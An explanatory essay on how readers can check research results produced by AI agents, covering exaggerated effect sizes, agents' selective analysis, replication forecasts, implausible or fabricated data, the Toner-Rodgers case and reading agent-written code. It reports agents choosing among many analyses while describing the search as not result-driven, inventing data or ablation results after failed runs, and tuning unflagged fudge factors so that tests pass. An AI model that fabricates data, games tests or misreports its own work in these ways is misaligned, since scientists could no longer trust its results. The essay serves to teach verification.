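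A claimed effect can also be compared with the effect of a cause known to be strong. A year of ordinary teaching usually raises secondary-school pupils' test scores by less than half a standard deviation, so the 20-minute lesson would have to raise scores by more than two years of school does.

Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, recommend thinking about how an effect varies between people before guessing its average. Perhaps a third of the pupils already study well and another third ignore the advice. If the rest gain half a standard deviation, which is generous, the average gain is about 0.17 standard deviations.

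A researcher can also measure an upper limit on the effect. *Maximal positive controls* (Hilgard, 2021) proposes running the experiment with a manipulation so strong that it should produce about the largest effect the measure can show. Hilgard used this method to check a 2013 experiment in which people played violent or non-violent video games on three days. By the third day the groups differed by 3.5 standard deviations, so a random player of the violent games would have outscored a random player of the others 99 times in 100. Hilgard found that a much stronger manipulation produced an effect only half as large. Such a limit is generous, since few real causes are as strong as the manipulation used to set it, so a result that exceeds it is very hard to justify.

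Some ceilings are purely mathematical. Van Tilburg and Van Tilburg (2023), in *Impossible hypotheses and effect size limits*, point out that the relations among several variables restrict one another. If quantity 1 has correlation a with quantity 2, and quantity 2 has correlation b with quantity 3, the correlation between 1 and 3 must lie within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If two maths tests have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and hours of sleep have a correlation of 0.1 with the first test, then sleep's correlation with the second test must lie between −0.34 and 0.52. If an agent reports 0.7 for the same pupils, a reader can tell it has made a mistake without knowing anything about sleep or teaching.

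An effect above the ceiling often has an ordinary explanation. If the agent divided the difference by the standard error of a group's average instead of the standard deviation, then with 100 pupils in each group d came out ten times too large, and the lesson's real effect was 0.12. The data may also have been invented.

### Why significant effects tend to be too large

An effect below the ceiling can still be exaggerated. In a trial of 400 people in two equal groups, the standard error of d is about 0.1, so chance typically moves the estimate about 0.1 from the truth. An estimate is significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 0.1 = 0.196 from zero. If the true effect is 0.1, the smallest significant estimate is therefore almost twice as large.

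About 17% of such trials reach significance. Leaving aside the very few that do so in the wrong direction, their average estimate is

0.1 + 0.1 × (0.252 / 0.169) ≈ 0.25

where 0.252 is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff and 0.169 is the area beyond it. The significant trials overstate the effect about 2.5 times. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type M error, for magnitude, and an estimate with the wrong sign a Type S error. Both depend on how the true effect compares with the standard error, which is 0.1 throughout this table:

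| True effect | Trials that reach significance | Average significant estimate, ignoring sign | Exaggeration | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 6% | 0.24 | 9.4 times | 24% |
| 0.05 | 8% | 0.24 | 4.8 times | 9% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 0.25 | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 0.28 | 1.4 times | Under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 0.33 | 1.1 times | Under 0.1% |

The average significant estimate is about 0.25 whether the true effect is 0.1 or 0.025, because the size of a significant result in a noisy study depends mostly on the noise.

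A reader can quickly check a reported effect by halving the width of its 95% confidence interval, which gives roughly the smallest estimate that could have been significant. If that is larger than any effect she finds plausible, the reported effect is almost certainly too large, even if a real effect exists. A trial needs about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

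The test depends on the reader's guess about the true effect, and Gelman and Carlin say that finding a reasonable value is the hardest part. Lakens (2025) notes that Gelman has since described the calculations as having "rhetorical value" and said that he would not use them in practice, although the 2014 article recommends them both before and after data collection. A rough guess is enough for a sanity check. A reader who believes the true effect is below 0.1 reaches the same verdict on an estimate of 0.25 whatever value below 0.1 she picks.

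The shrinkage in SCORE, from 0.25 to 0.10, is probably partly of this kind, because the researchers tested only positive findings again.

### When an agent chooses the analysis

The table assumes that each trial has one analysis, but an AI agent can run a hundred and report one. If the 400 people have 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a true effect of 0.1, at least one will be significant about 98% of the time. The largest estimate will average about 0.29, which is more exaggerated than the average significant result from a single analysis.

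In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of an employment programme in which every true effect was zero. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, measured after 6 and 12 months. The researchers encouraged AI agents to explore the data and asked them for one "compelling, defensible finding". A single test chosen in advance would be significant in 5% of trials. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, and GPT-6-Luna in 97 out of 99.

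Testing all 18 outcomes would explain a rate of about 60% if they were independent. Reaching 98% takes the equivalent of about 76 independent tests, so GPT-6-Luna must also have varied the other choices left open to it, such as which participants to include and what to adjust for.

Each analysis was sound by itself. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' programs on new data with no real effects, 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, as expected. A reader checking the reported method would have found nothing wrong. A ceiling on plausible effect sizes wouldn't have helped either, because with 2,000 participants an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is significant, and nobody would call that implausibly large.

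Gunsilius and colleagues propose rerunning the agent on random subsets of the data. If it chooses an analysis freely, it should choose it about as often on subsets where the analysis looks good as on subsets where it doesn't. GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again on 10.1% of the subsets that gave a p-value at least as low as the original, and on 0.31% of the others. The corrected p-value is

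p′ = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

where a and b are those two rates. With these averages, a reported p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.25. The correction cut the share of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but it took 640 reruns of the agent for each finding. It also misses real effects. In a version with a true effect on employment and 240 reruns, it detected the effect in about half of the trials, against 79% for a test chosen in advance. A scientist who plans ahead has a cheaper option. She can keep part of the data from the agent and run its final program on that part, at the price of a smaller sample for each step.

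Asking the agent to correct for its own search doesn't solve the problem, because the list of tests it corrects for also depends on what it saw. Its account of the search can also be misleading. Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna play analyst for a pro-immigration think tank that wanted the most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. The agent tried six outcomes, got a negative estimate for each and reported the clearest one. In its log, it called the extra tests a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". In the reruns, the agent was 2.4 times as likely to choose this analysis when the result looked good. The p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030, so the finding stayed significant.

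In that case the agent favoured a clear result over the one its client would have liked. Whether agents also lean towards a stated opinion seems to depend on the model. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for welfare. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one, which cost about $1.68 and took about 15 minutes of computing. Agents with opposing beliefs often reported opposite conclusions from the same data. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields judged summaries of 40 of the analyses, and for 31 of them a majority found no major error.

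Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the immigration result with the same model, but it disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), telling agents to pick the defensible result closest to the hypothesis moved the estimates only slightly. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 19% to 26% for one agent and from 23% to 25% for the other. However, the second agent loosened its rule for declaring support, accepting either of two coefficients as sufficient in 5 of 20 runs, up from 1.

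The request also matters outside simulations. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run online experiments. In some sessions the agent recommended removing data from unfavourable days, and some people asked it whether any seven-day period was significant. A scientist who receives a finding from an agent should therefore ask to see the prompt as well as the list of analyses.

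### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Researchers have used prediction markets to test how well people can judge published findings without redoing them. Participants trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, so the price serves as a forecast. In one market, 162 social scientists traded on 41 online experiments. Researchers then repeated the 12 experiments with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest, and 83% of the first group replicated, compared with 33% of the second.

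In SCORE, 49% of the 164 papers replicated by the most common criterion, a significant result with the same pattern as the original. One team of forecasters used structured group discussion and was right 76% of the time by its best measure. Another used markets and was right 78% of the time by its best measure. If a forecaster is right 77% of the time, both for findings that replicate and for findings that don't, about 24% of the findings she expects to replicate will still fail. This is a useful reduction from the 51% that fail overall, though using each team's best measure probably overstates the forecasters' accuracy.

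Prediction markets also tend to be too optimistic. For 28 classic psychology experiments, market prices implied that 70% would replicate, but 57% did. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) used 70 studies to compare market prices with a forecast calculated only from the original statistics. The markets were again too optimistic, though their deviation from perfect accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.084), and the statistical forecast did better. A reader with no knowledge of the field could make that kind of forecast.

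Automated forecasts have improved, but unevenly. *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes a public competition that the Center for Open Science began in 2025. The competition scored entries by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25.

| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated among the top-rated fifth | Replicated among the bottom-rated fifth |
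|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points more than the bottom fifth | — |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The third round used studies of health behaviour instead of the SCORE studies, and the programs were overconfident about the claims they rated highest. Andrew Tyner, who worked on SCORE, told The New York Times (2026) that AI forecasts of replication were "still not that impressive" but might have some value.

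Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, let people trade alongside programs trained on 402 earlier replications. The mixed markets did at least as well as markets of programs alone, except in marketing and education. With five test studies in each of six fields, both the successes and the exceptions may be noise.

These programs are mostly not chatbots, and the evidence on language models addresses a related but different question. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026) that the models can forecast the results of experiments. Such a forecast could give a reader an expected effect size before she opens the report. It doesn't tell her whether a finding selected for its significance will hold up, and nobody in these competitions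 judged findings that an agent had selected. How much to trust a forecaster's judgement also depends on how much feedback she has had.

### Large effects that were real

A reader who rejects every surprisingly large effect will reject some true ones. In the early 1980s the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, caused most stomach and duodenal ulcers. Most doctors blamed acid and stress, and many doubted that bacteria could live in the stomach.

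Hentschel and colleagues (1993) gave patients with duodenal ulcers an acid-blocking drug with either antibiotics or a placebo. Within a year the ulcers came back in 8% of the antibiotic group and 86% of the placebo group. That is a d of about 2.5, twice the effect that seemed absurd for the school lesson. Yet a US government panel did not recommend antibiotics for ulcers until 1994, and the delay harmed patients.

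A sensible ceiling on effect size would not have ruled out the ulcer result. Doctors already knew that large effects were possible, because acid-blocking drugs could heal most ulcers and keep them from returning for as long as patients took the drugs. They objected to the proposed cause, not the size of the effect, and the two objections need separate answers. The estimate was also unlikely to be greatly exaggerated, because it was many times its standard error.

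A strong prior should raise the amount of evidence a reader asks for, but enough evidence should still be able to change her mind. For example, a reader might give a claim a 1% chance of being true. Independent teams then test it, each with one analysis chosen in advance, a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Each significant result multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, so her belief rises to 15% after the first, 77% after the second and 98% after the third. Her doubt means waiting for two or three studies, which matters little for a lesson plan but a lot for a treatment that people need now.

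The same arithmetic gives a different answer if the evidence comes from an agent that searches as freely as GPT-6-Luna did. Its results were significant in 98% of trials without an effect and in every trial with one, so each significant result multiplies the odds of a real effect by only about 1.02. After three such results, the reader's initial 1% probability would still be about 1%.

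## Recognizing implausible data

The data behind a reported effect can be implausible even when the size of the effect is believable. Data are implausible if the described measurement could not have produced them, or would do so only rarely. An implausible conclusion instead conflicts with what the reader knows about the world, as the claim that bacteria cause ulcers seemed to in the 1980s.

Suppose an AI agent reports that a fertilizer raised wheat yields by 5%, with gains between 4.9% and 5.1% on all 12 test plots. Most farmers would believe a 5% gain, but neighbouring plots usually differ by far more than these did, so a farmer could accept the conclusion and still doubt that anyone measured the yields.

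### Averages that no set of answers can give

Some reported numbers are mathematically impossible. Suppose an AI system summarizes a survey in which 28 people rated a treatment from 1 to 7 in whole numbers, and gives the average as 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 28 × 5.19 is 145.32. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of 28 whole-number ratings can average 5.19.

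*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced this check, whose name stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. An average of 28 answers can have only 28 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings, so the test catches about 72% of averages that are wrong at random. It catches about 20% with 80 answers and none with 100 or more. It therefore can't catch any errors if 28 people each answer four questions and the system averages all 112 answers.

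An average can fail the GRIM test for an innocent reason. If one person skipped the question, 27 ratings that add up to 140 do average 5.19. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) stresses that the test needs whole-number data and a known sample size. Brown and Heathers were able to test 71 psychology articles, and about half contained at least one impossible average. They obtained the data for nine articles and found reporting errors in them.

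The test works best on numbers that a person or language model wrote down without calculating them. If a program invents 28 ratings and then averages them, the average will always pass.

### Points too close to the curve

Error bars usually extend one standard error above and below each measured point. If the errors follow a bell curve and the bars are right, a point has a 68% chance of lying within one standard error of the true curve. For 20 independent points, the chance that all of them do is

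0.683²⁰ ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. About six of the 20 should miss. A graph on which every error bar touches the curve may look like a triumph, but it suggests that something is wrong with the bars, the points or the curve.

A reader who has the numbers can do a more sensitive version of this check by dividing each point's distance from the curve by its standard error, squaring the results and adding them up. For 20 points the sum should be about 20, give or take 6. If every point were half a standard error from the curve, the sum would be 5, and a sum that low occurs by chance about once in 3,600 times.

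Neither version proves that anyone invented the data. The error bars may be wide out of caution, or they may show the spread of single readings instead of the uncertainty of their average. They may include an error that shifts all the points together, such as a miscalibrated scale. A curve fitted to the points also passes closer to them than the true curve does, and each fitted constant lowers the expected sum by about 1.

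The same reasoning applies to standard deviations, which also vary by chance. With 15 people in a group, the standard deviation typically differs from its true value by about 19%, so six such groups with standard deviations between 2.1 and 2.2 would be odd. *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) describes how the psychologist Uri Simonsohn used such a test to show that two researchers' reported values were abnormally alike.

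Repeated values are an easily spotted sign of implausible data. *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication* (Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen, 2016) reproduces a table from a retracted psychology paper in which 15 of the 32 cells are duplicates. Last digits can also repeat too often. In 100 readings from an instrument that displays several digits, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear last about 10 times, give or take 3. But people who read a dial by eye favour 0 and 5, so a surplus of those may just be due to rounding.

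### The uncertainty band in Schwartz's project

A theoretical prediction can look too good in the same way. In the C-parameter project, Schwartz asked Claude to draw an uncertainty band around the predicted curve. The standard method is to vary the calculation's arbitrary energy scales and see how far the curve moves. He wanted Claude to vary the scales for the initial hard collision, the jets and the low-energy radiation. Claude judged the hard-collision variations too large and left them out. It then adjusted the curve to make it smoother.

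Schwartz was already suspicious by then. When he first read the draft closely, he questioned a term containing ln 3, and Claude admitted that it had been "just masking the problem". He then found parameters that Claude had adjusted to make plots match. After a few more days of corrections, he asked Claude to double-check. It found no more errors, and the new plot looked like what a physicist would hope for. Schwartz calls the plot "too good" but doesn't explain which step revealed the problem, so the case is weak evidence that a plot's appearance is enough to reveal one.

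The correct plot in the final paper looks similar to the altered one, so someone who knew only what such plots usually look like probably could not have told them apart. Asking for the three variations as separate curves would be a better check, because one set would be missing or would extend beyond the band.

### Invented data after a failed run

AI agents sometimes invent data when they can't produce real results. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce calculations from 30 physics papers and forbade them to type results directly into their programs. In several tasks, an agent wrote a plausible simulation, ran into errors or slow convergence, and then filled the output files using simplified formulas, typed-in numbers or hand-fitted curves.

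One task used DMRG, a method that calculates the behaviour of many interacting quantum particles by refining its answer in repeated sweeps. The agent's program had no working sweeps. The scripts that made the figures used exponential formulas with typed-in decay constants instead of the simulation, and several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. Because the files had the right format, it was hard to tell from them alone that the data were made up.

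You can sometimes still recognize fabricated data from the numbers. If a column reads 1.0000, 0.6065, 0.3679, 0.2231, each value is 0.6065 times the one before, to within rounding. A simulation of a finite system seldom produces such a pure exponential, because its edges and approximations distort it. Random numbers are harder to recognize, because they can have exactly the right amount of scatter and so pass the test with the 20 points. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), about AI agents for the Earth sciences, reports that after a failed download, agents used random-number generators to fill variables named like model output. The developers now scan the agents' code for this pattern and stop the run when they find it.

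*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes another case, in which an agent combining earlier studies could not read a table because it was an image. Although the tool that fetched the page warned that it could not "fabricate or estimate these numbers", the agent made up the averages from an assumed baseline and some descriptive remarks. It then reported a significant effect of −2.55 standard deviations. In magnitude, that is far above most effect-size ceilings, but the agent also reported an unremarkable 0.29. The paper calls such inventions rare.

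A reviewer's request can also prompt an AI to invent results. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), when an AI reviewer criticized a paper for lacking ablation studies, which remove parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes, the writing agent often invented some, and the paper's review score rose. Telling the agent not to invent data stopped it only when it also received enough real results.

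Not all agents do this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed all the code and model outputs behind two AI-written papers and found no hidden or misrepresented data. The agents had started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Two projects are too few to show how common this is, but they are a reason not to treat every agent's data as suspect.

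### The Toner-Rodgers paper

People invent data too, and one prominent case shows that readers can overlook implausible data when the conclusion is believable. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about a large, unnamed US company that had given 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for designing materials. According to the paper, the scientists discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the most productive scientists gained the most. The paper was cited in Congress within weeks.

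On 16 May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" (*Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). According to The Atlantic, the preprint server that hosted the paper later removed it.

The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a writer trained in materials science, lists signs that something was wrong:

- Very few US companies employ that many materials researchers, and fewer still spread them so evenly over fields as different as metal alloys and biomaterials.
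- The company had hundreds of teams of similar size that all did similar work and tracked the same measures.
- Almost every analysis gave a clear, significant result.
- The paper compared the atomic structures of new and existing materials on a single scale. An alloy and a polymer differ from their own predecessors in such different ways that one scale would need a sophisticated correction, which the paper didn't mention.
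- The resulting graph looked much like one from a paper about new drugs that Toner-Rodgers had cited.

The tidy results were probably the weakest of these signs. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting each of ten real and unrelated effects, it will detect all ten only 11% of the time. But the outcomes in this paper were related and the sample was large, so a long run of significant results was more likely than that. Checking the third and fifth signs would require access to the data, whereas anybody could have asked which company matched the description.

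*An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (Dugan and Lahart, 2025) describes why Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, doubted the student's study. He thought the technology sounded too good for the time when the company in the study supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two US materials companies with enough scientists to be that company, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. In January 2025 he wrote to Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, the MIT economists who had championed the work. They looked into it and took the case to the university.

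Both companies told the reporters that they had not run the experiment or shared data. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. MIT has not published the findings of its review, so it isn't publicly known whether any genuine data existed.

Another clue was that the number of teams fell from 421 in the April 2024 draft to 221 in the September draft, and the share of ideas that came from the AI tool fell from more than three-quarters to 57%. Redefining a team could explain the first change, but a reader with both drafts would have had good reason to ask why the figures changed.

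Economists missed the problem partly because most of them couldn't see the signs in the materials science, and because the department assumed its students were honest. The paper also contradicted some of its supporters' views. Autor had hoped AI would narrow differences between workers, and Acemoglu had doubted it would make them much more productive.

Knowledge of materials was not enough by itself to make readers question the paper. The blog's author had seen the press coverage, found the conclusion unsurprising and did not open the paper. The physicist who wrote *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted* works on computational materials and had also taken the findings at face value. Robert Palgrave, who had already helped re-analyse the A-Lab's results, questioned the paper when it came out, mainly because it is hard to define how new a material is.

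### How well tests detect fabricated data

Researchers have tested statistical methods on data known or judged to be false. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019) compared results that psychologists had fabricated on request with genuine results on the same topics. Crone compared 70 psychology papers retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 similar papers.

| Method | Data fabricated on request | Retracted papers |
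|---|---|---|
| Unusually large effects | Fairly good to excellent | Median d of 0.95, against 0.57 in the other papers |
| Standard deviations that are too alike | Fairly good to excellent | Not tested |
| Unrealistic correlations between variables | Fairly good to excellent | Not tested |
| Patterns in digits | No better than chance | Not tested |
| GRIM | Not tested | 98.0% of averages passed, against 98.5% |

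Averages in the retracted papers failed the GRIM test only about 1.3 times as often as those in the other papers (2.0% against 1.5%). The test catches misreported numbers well, but a failure is only weak evidence of fraud. The retracted papers even contained fewer misreported p-values than the others, perhaps because people who invent results take care over them. The effect-size method's success may be inflated, since large effects could have helped draw attention to the retracted papers.

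These studies tested formulas, and there is less evidence on how well people recognize implausible data unaided. The MIT case suggests that experts can easily miss invented data when they have no reason to look for it.

Language models can now produce data that pass many of the tests. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for fictional eye studies. The datasets failed 103 of 304 checks, with errors such as wrong ages, first visits on weekends and repeated last digits. The researchers then wrote detailed instructions for avoiding these faults, and 12 new datasets failed only 14 of 304 checks. Four of the 12 passed as authentic. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and current ones would probably need less help.

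Realistic correlations between variables seem harder to invent. *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity* (2026) gave three newer models summary statistics for real hip-fracture patients and asked for matching data. The average ages were within 0.2 years of the true 85.6, but the correlations, which the prompt had not supplied, differed substantially from the real ones. A clinician could check whether older and frailer patients recover more slowly in the data, as expected. But a model that knows the expected correlations can aim for them too. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) argues that matching statistics cannot show that data came from a real measurement, because a vast number of invented datasets would match equally well.

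Some wrong numbers pass every plausibility check because they are real results of a different calculation. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numerical claims in 18 papers by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. Searching the files for the number would have accepted 87–95% of these. It is more useful to check which run produced the number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program to do this, and it was right about 78 of the 85 claims it certified. However, it certified only about a quarter of the claims it examined, and human annotators traced most of the rest to the right source, so a number that the program can't trace is still probably supported.

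## Reading the code behind a result

A wrong calculation can also give the right number, and then checking that number won't expose the mistake. Suppose an AI agent writes a program to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, tests it at 10 °C and gets 50 °F, which is correct. But the program doubles the temperature and adds 30, when it should multiply by 1.8 and add 32. The two rules agree only at 10 °C, and at 100 °C the program gives 230 °F instead of 212 °F. Anyone who reads that line of code can see the mistake, whatever temperature the agent tested.

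The right rule is seldom so well known in research code. Nguyen had a reference code to test against in his cosmology project, but a wrong calculation still passed.

### The wrong structure

Nguyen's agent had to calculate nine curves showing how strongly galaxies cluster at different scales. The agent solved 12 of the 15 issues in Nguyen's log, ten of them alone, and the other three needed him.

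Three of the nine curves describe galaxies in their true positions, and after 24 sessions the agent's results for these were within 1% of the reference code's. The other six describe galaxies as a survey maps them. Astronomers work out a galaxy's distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light, but the galaxy's own motion towards or away from us also changes the redshift. This distorts the map along the line of sight but not across it.

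The agent's errors in these six curves ranged from 8% to 86%. It spent 33 of the project's 57 sessions trying to remove them by adjusting coefficients, but each change improved one curve and made another worse.

No choice of coefficients could have worked. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint ripple in the clustering, and the later movement of matter blurs it by a factor of

e^(−k²Σ²)

where k is the wavenumber and Σ² sets the amount of blurring. The agent's program used the same Σ² in every direction. In a redshift map, Σ² is larger along the line of sight than across it by a factor of (1 + f)², where f measures how fast cosmic structure is growing. For the period Nguyen tested, f is about 0.7, so the factor is about 2.9. The program handled direction with tables of coefficients that the agent had worked out in advance, and such tables can't represent an exponential that changes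 with the angle.

Nguyen's abstract lists this fault among those the tests missed, but the six curves failed their tests throughout. A failed test shows the size of an error but not its cause, and the agent kept looking for the cause in the coefficients.

Early on, the agent had found two routes through the reference code, one with equal blurring in all directions and one with blurring that depends on the angle. The second was the right structure, but the agent had chosen the first, which was simpler. Nguyen first asked it to consider whether its structure was wrong, without mentioning any physics. The agent defended its design and carried on. When he named the missing idea, it rewrote the program in a single session to calculate the clustering at several angles and combine the results. Four of the six curves then came within 1% of the reference code, and the other two were 1–2% off.

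### The factor of 0.27

The agent traced the remaining error to the formula for the simplest part of the prediction:

P(k) = P_smooth(k) + e^(−Σ²k²) (1 + Σ²k²) P_ripple(k)

The agent scaled the correction in the brackets by a factor α, tried values between 0 and 1, and kept 0.27, which brought the largest error across the nine curves below 1%. Every test passed. Nguyen's written rules banned fudge factors, meaning numbers tuned only to make a test pass, but the agent treated α as a free parameter of an existing formula and didn't flag it.

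Nguyen asked the agent "what does α correspond to in the perturbation theory derivation" (perturbation theory is the approximation method behind the software) and whether it had copied the number from the reference code. The agent confirmed that α came from neither the derivation nor the reference code. Nguyen then pointed out that this part of the formula also needed blurring that depends on the angle. The fix took three lines of code, which moved the calculation inside the program's existing loop over angles. All nine curves then passed without any tuned number.

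In another part of the paper, Nguyen gives a different account of how the factor was found. Setting α to 0 pushed errors in the first three curves above 1%, which suggested that α was compensating for a fault elsewhere. Both accounts may be true, but asking about the source is the stronger check, because setting a legitimate coefficient to 0 can also make the results worse.

The factor stayed in the code for about 50 minutes. If it had remained, the software would have been calibrated to one set of cosmological parameters and wrong at others, though Nguyen doesn't report by how much. He had required tests at several sets of parameters from the start, but those tests didn't expose the factor. His count of ten issues that the agent solved alone is also slightly too high, because it appears to include one where the agent added the 0.27.

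### Research code that runs and is wrong

Most scientists have no reference code, so they have to rely more on reading the program itself. In the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, none of the six agent set-ups fully reproduced any of the 30 physics papers. The best set-up, which used GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the method, 43% for the correctness of its code and 21% for matching the published numbers. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February 2026.

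The agent's most common fault was to describe the right equations in its notes but get a sign, a normalization factor or an index wrong in its code. These mistakes often produced no error message. In a simulation of atoms losing electrons in a strong laser field, the agent reversed one condition and so excluded the main ways this happens.

In another task, the agent had to model atomic nuclei with a method in which the particles and the forces on them determine each other, so the program must recalculate both until they agree. The agent instead used a simpler equation with fixed forces. The total binding energies and sizes of the nuclei came out reasonably well, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the tolerance was 0.5 million. A physicist who checked only the total energies and sizes could have accepted the program, but looking in the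 code for the repeated recalculation would have shown that it was missing.

*ResearchCodeBench*, a set of 212 programming tasks from machine-learning research, gives a rough idea of how common such errors are. Kong and colleagues report that the best model solved 37.3% of the tasks and that 58.6% of errors were semantic, meaning the code ran but did the wrong thing. Newer models probably solve more of the tasks, but most errors of this kind would still not produce an error message.

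### How to read code without being a programmer

Suppose an AI agent reports the average dose in a drug trial, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The program behind the figure contains these lines:

```
try:
    weight = float(row["weight_kg"])
except ValueError:
    weight = 70.0
dose_per_kg = 0.85 * float(row["dose_mg"]) / weight
```

The program reads a patient's weight, or uses 70 kg if it can't. It then divides the dose by the weight and multiplies the result by 0.85. A doctor who has never programmed can check this in four steps.

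First, she can follow one number from input to output. She opens the original data file herself and picks a patient who weighs 56 kg and took 140 mg. By hand she gets 140 / 56 = 2.5, but the program gives 2.125. In a longer program, she can ask the agent to print the value after every step for this patient and check each step with a calculator. These printed values are better evidence than the agent's explanation of its code, which may describe what the program should do rather than what it does. In interviews for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), one researcher said that when he didn't want to look through the code, he asked the model what it had changed.

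Next, the doctor asks for the source of every constant. She should look up each source herself, since agents sometimes invent references. The 0.85 might be the share of a swallowed dose that reaches the blood. If so, there should be a published measurement of it, and the report should not call the result the dose taken. Or the agent may have added the 0.85 to make a total match. Fitted numbers are not always wrong. Nguyen's software contains several, but each stands for a specific physical effect.

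The third step is to look for fallbacks, lines that substitute a value when something fails. One hospital in the trial might write weights with a decimal comma, such as 56,5. The program can't read this as a number, so it gives every patient from that hospital a weight of 70 kg. The average weight will look normal, because 70 kg is a common weight. Searching the code for words such as "except", "default", "fallback" and "placeholder" finds many of these lines, and the doctor can ask how many patients each one affected. Nguyen's software also had a fixed fallback value for the distance that sound waves travelled in the early universe, and it stayed in the code until after the first release.

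Some failures happen outside the program she is reading. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents, and confirmed 91 failures in which a tool call seemed to succeed but data or functions were missing, and neither the agent nor the user received a warning. Of these, 52 arose in the interfaces of the underlying services and 25 in the code that connects the tools to them. The doctor can catch some of these failures by counting records. If the trial had 400 patients and the program analysed 362, the other 38 need an explanation.

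Finally, she finds out which inputs the agent tested and reruns the program with very different ones. If she doubles a patient's weight, the dose per kilogram should halve. If she types the 56 kg as "56,0", the result drops from 2.125 to 1.7, which exposes the fallback. A second temperature is enough to expose the Fahrenheit program, because two different straight lines meet at no more than one point. Exposing a formula with a tuned factor may take several inputs.

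The four steps are weaker at finding something that the code leaves out. In one of Qiu and colleagues' tasks, a program left out a reordering step, and as a result a laser pulse fell outside the period the program was meant to record. No line was wrong, so a reader had nothing to question. The reader can list the steps in the method description and look for each one in the code, but the description may be wrong too. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that an agent asked to program a published model tends to copy the mistakes in the model's description.

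### How many errors readers find

The best evidence on reading code comes from human-written research. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), teams re-examined 110 recent articles using the original data and code, and reproduced the published results about 85% of the time. According to the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics* (2024), they also found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, excluding minor problems such as missing software packages.

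Rerunning a program is therefore not enough to find its errors. Even if every study that failed to reproduce had a coding error, about 10% of all the studies would still have had errors in code that gave the published results. The articles came from journals that require authors to share their code, so errors may be more common elsewhere.

The teams needed time and skill to find these errors. They spent an average of 13 active days on each article, far longer than a sanity check takes. Teams with more coding experience found that fewer results held up when they changed the analysis. The article suggests that experienced people are better at spotting weak results, though they may have run harsher tests.

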